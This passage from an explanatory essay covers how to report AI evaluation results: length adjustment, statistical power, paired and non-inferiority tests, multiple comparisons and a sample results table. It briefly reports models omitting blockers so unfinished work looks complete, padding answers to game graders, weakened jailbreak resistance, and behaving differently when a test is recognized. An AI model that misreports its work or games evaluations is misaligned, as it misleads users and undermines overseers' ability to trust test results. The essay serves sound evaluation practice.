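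An average over all the alignment tests might well have hidden this. Users would also have trouble noticing it, since a report that doesn't mention the missing file looks like a report of finished work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a separate section, "Blocker Deception". OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions, but people who use the models elsewhere may not benefit.

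In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI also disclosed that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. The company partly fixed the problem by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) describes complaints from outside OpenAI's tests. Early testers saw the models get stuck in loops or stop before finishing a task, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI believes some of these reviewers missed last-minute improvements. If so, their complaints may not apply to the released models. A developer's own results could also come from a version that differs from the released one, so a report should name the exact version tested.

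### Adjusting for length

In 2026, some published HealthBench scores began to include an adjustment for answer length. A longer answer has more chances to meet criteria, so a model can raise its score just by writing more. One adjustment subtracts points for every character beyond a limit.

To see what this can do, take three results from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and subtract one point for every 1,000 characters above 3,000. The size of the penalty is invented:

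| Model | Average length (characters) | Coverage | Adjusted coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3,000 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum | 11,700 | 32.1 | 23.4 | 26.0 |
| Trained on the sum, shorter answers | 6,800 | 30.4 | 26.6 | 27.1 |

The adjustment turns the apparent gain from ordinary training into a loss, which is a fairer picture. But the model with shorter answers now ties with the untrained one, although its appropriateness score is half as high. The ranking also depends on the size of the penalty. With half a point per 1,000 characters, the model trained on the sum would score about 27.8 and beat the untrained one again. An adjusted score is still a composite, so readers also need the unadjusted score and the average length.

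### How many cases it takes

A common objection to splitting results is that the pieces become too small to mean anything. Suppose a model makes some error in 5 percent of cases, and its developers test each version on 500 independent cases. If nothing has changed, the 95 percent margin on the difference between the versions is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{500}} \approx 0.027$$

or about 2.7 percentage points. A rise to 7 percent, from 25 errors to 35, is within that margin and can pass unseen. In fact, a standard test would detect a true rise of this size only about a quarter of the time.

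The chance of detecting a real change is called the power of the test. For 80 percent power, the number of cases needed per version is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.07 \times 0.93)}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}200$$

That is a lot of cases for one category, especially if doctors have to check them. But larger changes take far fewer:

| Rise in the error rate | Cases per version for 80% power |
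|---|---|
| 5% to 7% | About 2,200 |
| 5% to 10% | About 430 |
| 14.1% to 25.0% (the simulated robot opening the wrong drawer) | About 210 |
| 10% to 50% (wrong doses in the summarization example) | About 20 |

So the objection is strong for small changes in rare errors, but it matters much less for the large changes that developers most need to catch. Developers can also test fewer documents by selecting ones where the error could occur. If 5 percent of documents contain a dose, they would need about 400 random documents to get 20 with doses, but they could instead collect 20 documents with doses directly.

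These numbers apply to independent cases. Ten claims from one answer are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the question may get them all wrong. Asking the same question 50 times, as Xu and Wu did, shows how reliably a model answers that question but gives little evidence of how it answers others.

### Giving both versions the same cases

Developers can often use fewer cases if they test both versions on the same ones. Some cases are hard for any version, and a paired test removes that variation by counting only the cases where the two versions' results differ. McNemar's test is the usual choice for yes-or-no results. It checks whether the differences favor one version more often than chance would explain.

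Here are two ways that errors could rise from 25 to 35 on the same 500 cases:

| | Both wrong | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Chance of a split this uneven if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same errors | 23 | 12 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Mostly different errors | 5 | 30 | 20 | 20% |

If the two sets of errors are mostly the same, the two-point rise in the error rate is fairly clear, with a 95 percent interval of 0.5 to 3.5 points. If they are mostly different, the interval is −0.8 to 4.8 points, so pairing the results has hardly helped. A report that gives only the two error rates doesn't show which case applies.

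### Showing that nothing got much worse

A small test will miss most small regressions, so a developer who tests 500 cases and finds no significant difference hasn't shown that the new version is safe. In drug trials, researchers face a similar problem when they want to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. They set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they will accept, and the new treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval is better than that limit.

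Suppose developers will accept a rise of up to 2 percentage points in the rate of some error. If each version is tested on its own 500 cases and errs in 5 percent of them, the observed change is zero, but the 95 percent confidence interval reaches 2.7 points, so the new version fails the 2-point limit. To give a version with an unchanged error rate an 80 percent chance of passing, they would need about 1,900 cases per version. A 1-point limit would require about 7,500. If both versions answer the same cases and only 2 percent of the cases change outcome, half in each direction, about 1,600 cases would be enough for the 1-point limit.

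This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer who wants to release the model, instead of on its users. It can also block or delay a version that is better in every way. The right limit depends on how much harm the error does, which statistics can't determine. Developers should set the limit before they see the results, because otherwise a team that finds a possible rise of 2.5 points can choose a limit of 3 so that the model passes.

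### Twenty categories at once

More categories mean more false alarms. If a model hasn't changed and its developers run 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or 64 percent. Some of those alarms would be for improvements. The chance of at least one false alarm for a regression is about 40 percent.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests, so each category has to meet a threshold of 0.25 percent. This brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5 percent, but makes real regressions harder to detect. With 2,200 cases per version, the chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 7 percent drops from 80 to 41 percent. Restoring it to 80 percent would take about 4,200 cases per version.

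The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It ranks the p-values (the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed) and compares the smallest with 0.25 percent, the next with 0.5 percent, the next with 0.75 percent, and so on. It flags every category up to the last one that meets its threshold. If the three smallest p-values are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 percent and the rest are large, it flags three categories, while Bonferroni's method flags one.

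For safety testing, it may be better to test each category at the 5 percent level without correcting for multiple comparisons, then retest any flagged category on fresh cases. Out of 20 unchanged categories, one would raise a false alarm on average, and it would have a 5 percent chance of raising another on the retest. A false alarm requires only one more test, whereas a missed regression reaches users. Retesting can also miss regressions. If each test has 80 percent power, both tests will flag a real regression only 64 percent of the time.

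If a new version must pass a non-inferiority test in every category, adding categories doesn't make it easier for a harmful version to pass, so no correction for multiple comparisons is needed to protect users. But each added category makes it more likely that a developer's good version will fail. With six independent categories and an 80 percent chance of passing each, a good version would pass all six only 26 percent of the time.

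### When the categories become targets

Publishing a category's score gives developers a reason to raise it, and they can sometimes do that without improving the model, as the added safety disclaimers in Mahmoud's medical runs showed. A table of 20 categories could give them 20 scores to raise this way.

Choosing a version by its test results can make its error rate look too low, even if no version was trained on the reported categories. Suppose a team tests 20 candidate versions on 500 cases each, and every version has a true error rate of 5 percent. The version with the fewest errors will show a rate of about 3.2 percent on average, but only by chance. Testing the chosen version on fresh cases would remove this effect.

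Held-out categories partly solve the broader problem, as long as developers don't use them to choose between versions either. Developers can publish the category names while keeping the cases private, or have an outside group run the tests. But once developers change the model because of a held-out result, that category is no longer fully held out for the next version, so someone has to keep writing new categories.

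Even held-out tests are less useful if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. He argues that tests are likely to become more misleading over time, so similar scores mean developers are losing ground. That is plausible but hard to verify from the scores alone, so checking samples from real use would help. For example, the hallucination section of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card covers performance in cases that users had flagged.

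This objection doesn't favor reporting only a total, since the total is a target too. If developers work to reduce severe invented facts and people confirm that there are fewer, the target was useful. The danger is greatest when the only evidence comes from a judge that detects the error poorly, as with omissions in clinical notes.

### A results table

Here is how the results might look for two versions of a model that summarizes documents. The numbers are invented. Both versions summarized the same 2,000 documents, plus another 400 chosen because they contain drug doses. An error is severe if it could change an important decision. A summary with both minor and severe invented facts counts only as severe. The team set the limits before testing.

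| Error and severity | Used in the reward? | Summaries with the error, old → new | Newly wrong / fixed | Change in points (95% interval) | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing main point (moderate) | Yes | 800 → 400 | 100 / 500 | −20.0 (−22.2 to −17.8) | +2.0 | Passes |
| Awkward writing (minor) | Yes | 400 → 200 | 80 / 280 | −10.0 (−11.8 to −8.2) | +3.0 | Passes |
| Invented fact (minor) | Yes | 120 → 130 | 50 / 40 | +0.5 (−0.4 to +1.4) | +2.0 | Passes |
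| Invented fact (severe) | Yes | 20 → 50 | 36 / 6 | +1.5 (+0.9 to +2.1) | +0.5 | Over the limit |
| Wrong dose, 400 documents (severe) | Yes | 8 → 10 | 6 / 4 | +0.5 (−1.0 to +2.0) | +0.5 | More cases needed |
| Quote credited to the wrong person (moderate) | No, held out | 60 → 90 | 54 / 24 | +1.5 (+0.6 to +2.4) | +1.0 | More cases needed |

With the weights from the earlier example (0.5 for coverage, 0.3 for fluency and 0.2 for faithfulness), the total for the 2,000 documents rises from 0.73 to 0.85. The 30 additional summaries with severe invented facts lower the total by only 0.003, but they put the new version over a limit the team set in advance, so the team shouldn't release it as it is.

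The two unsettled results need different responses. Misattributed quotes have clearly become more common, and testing more cases would show whether the increase is above the limit. The test can't show whether wrong doses have become more or less common.

Below the table, the team should list the exact versions, the judge and the average length of the summaries. It should also plant errors of each type in some summaries and report how many the judge catches. If the judge catches only half of the missing main points, the counts in that row are too low.

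More testing won't always be practical. If the true rate of wrong doses hasn't changed and answers keep flipping as often as they did here, the team would need about 7,800 documents with doses for an 80 percent chance of meeting the half-point limit. It may be easier to have software compare every dose with the source document and send any mismatch to a person.
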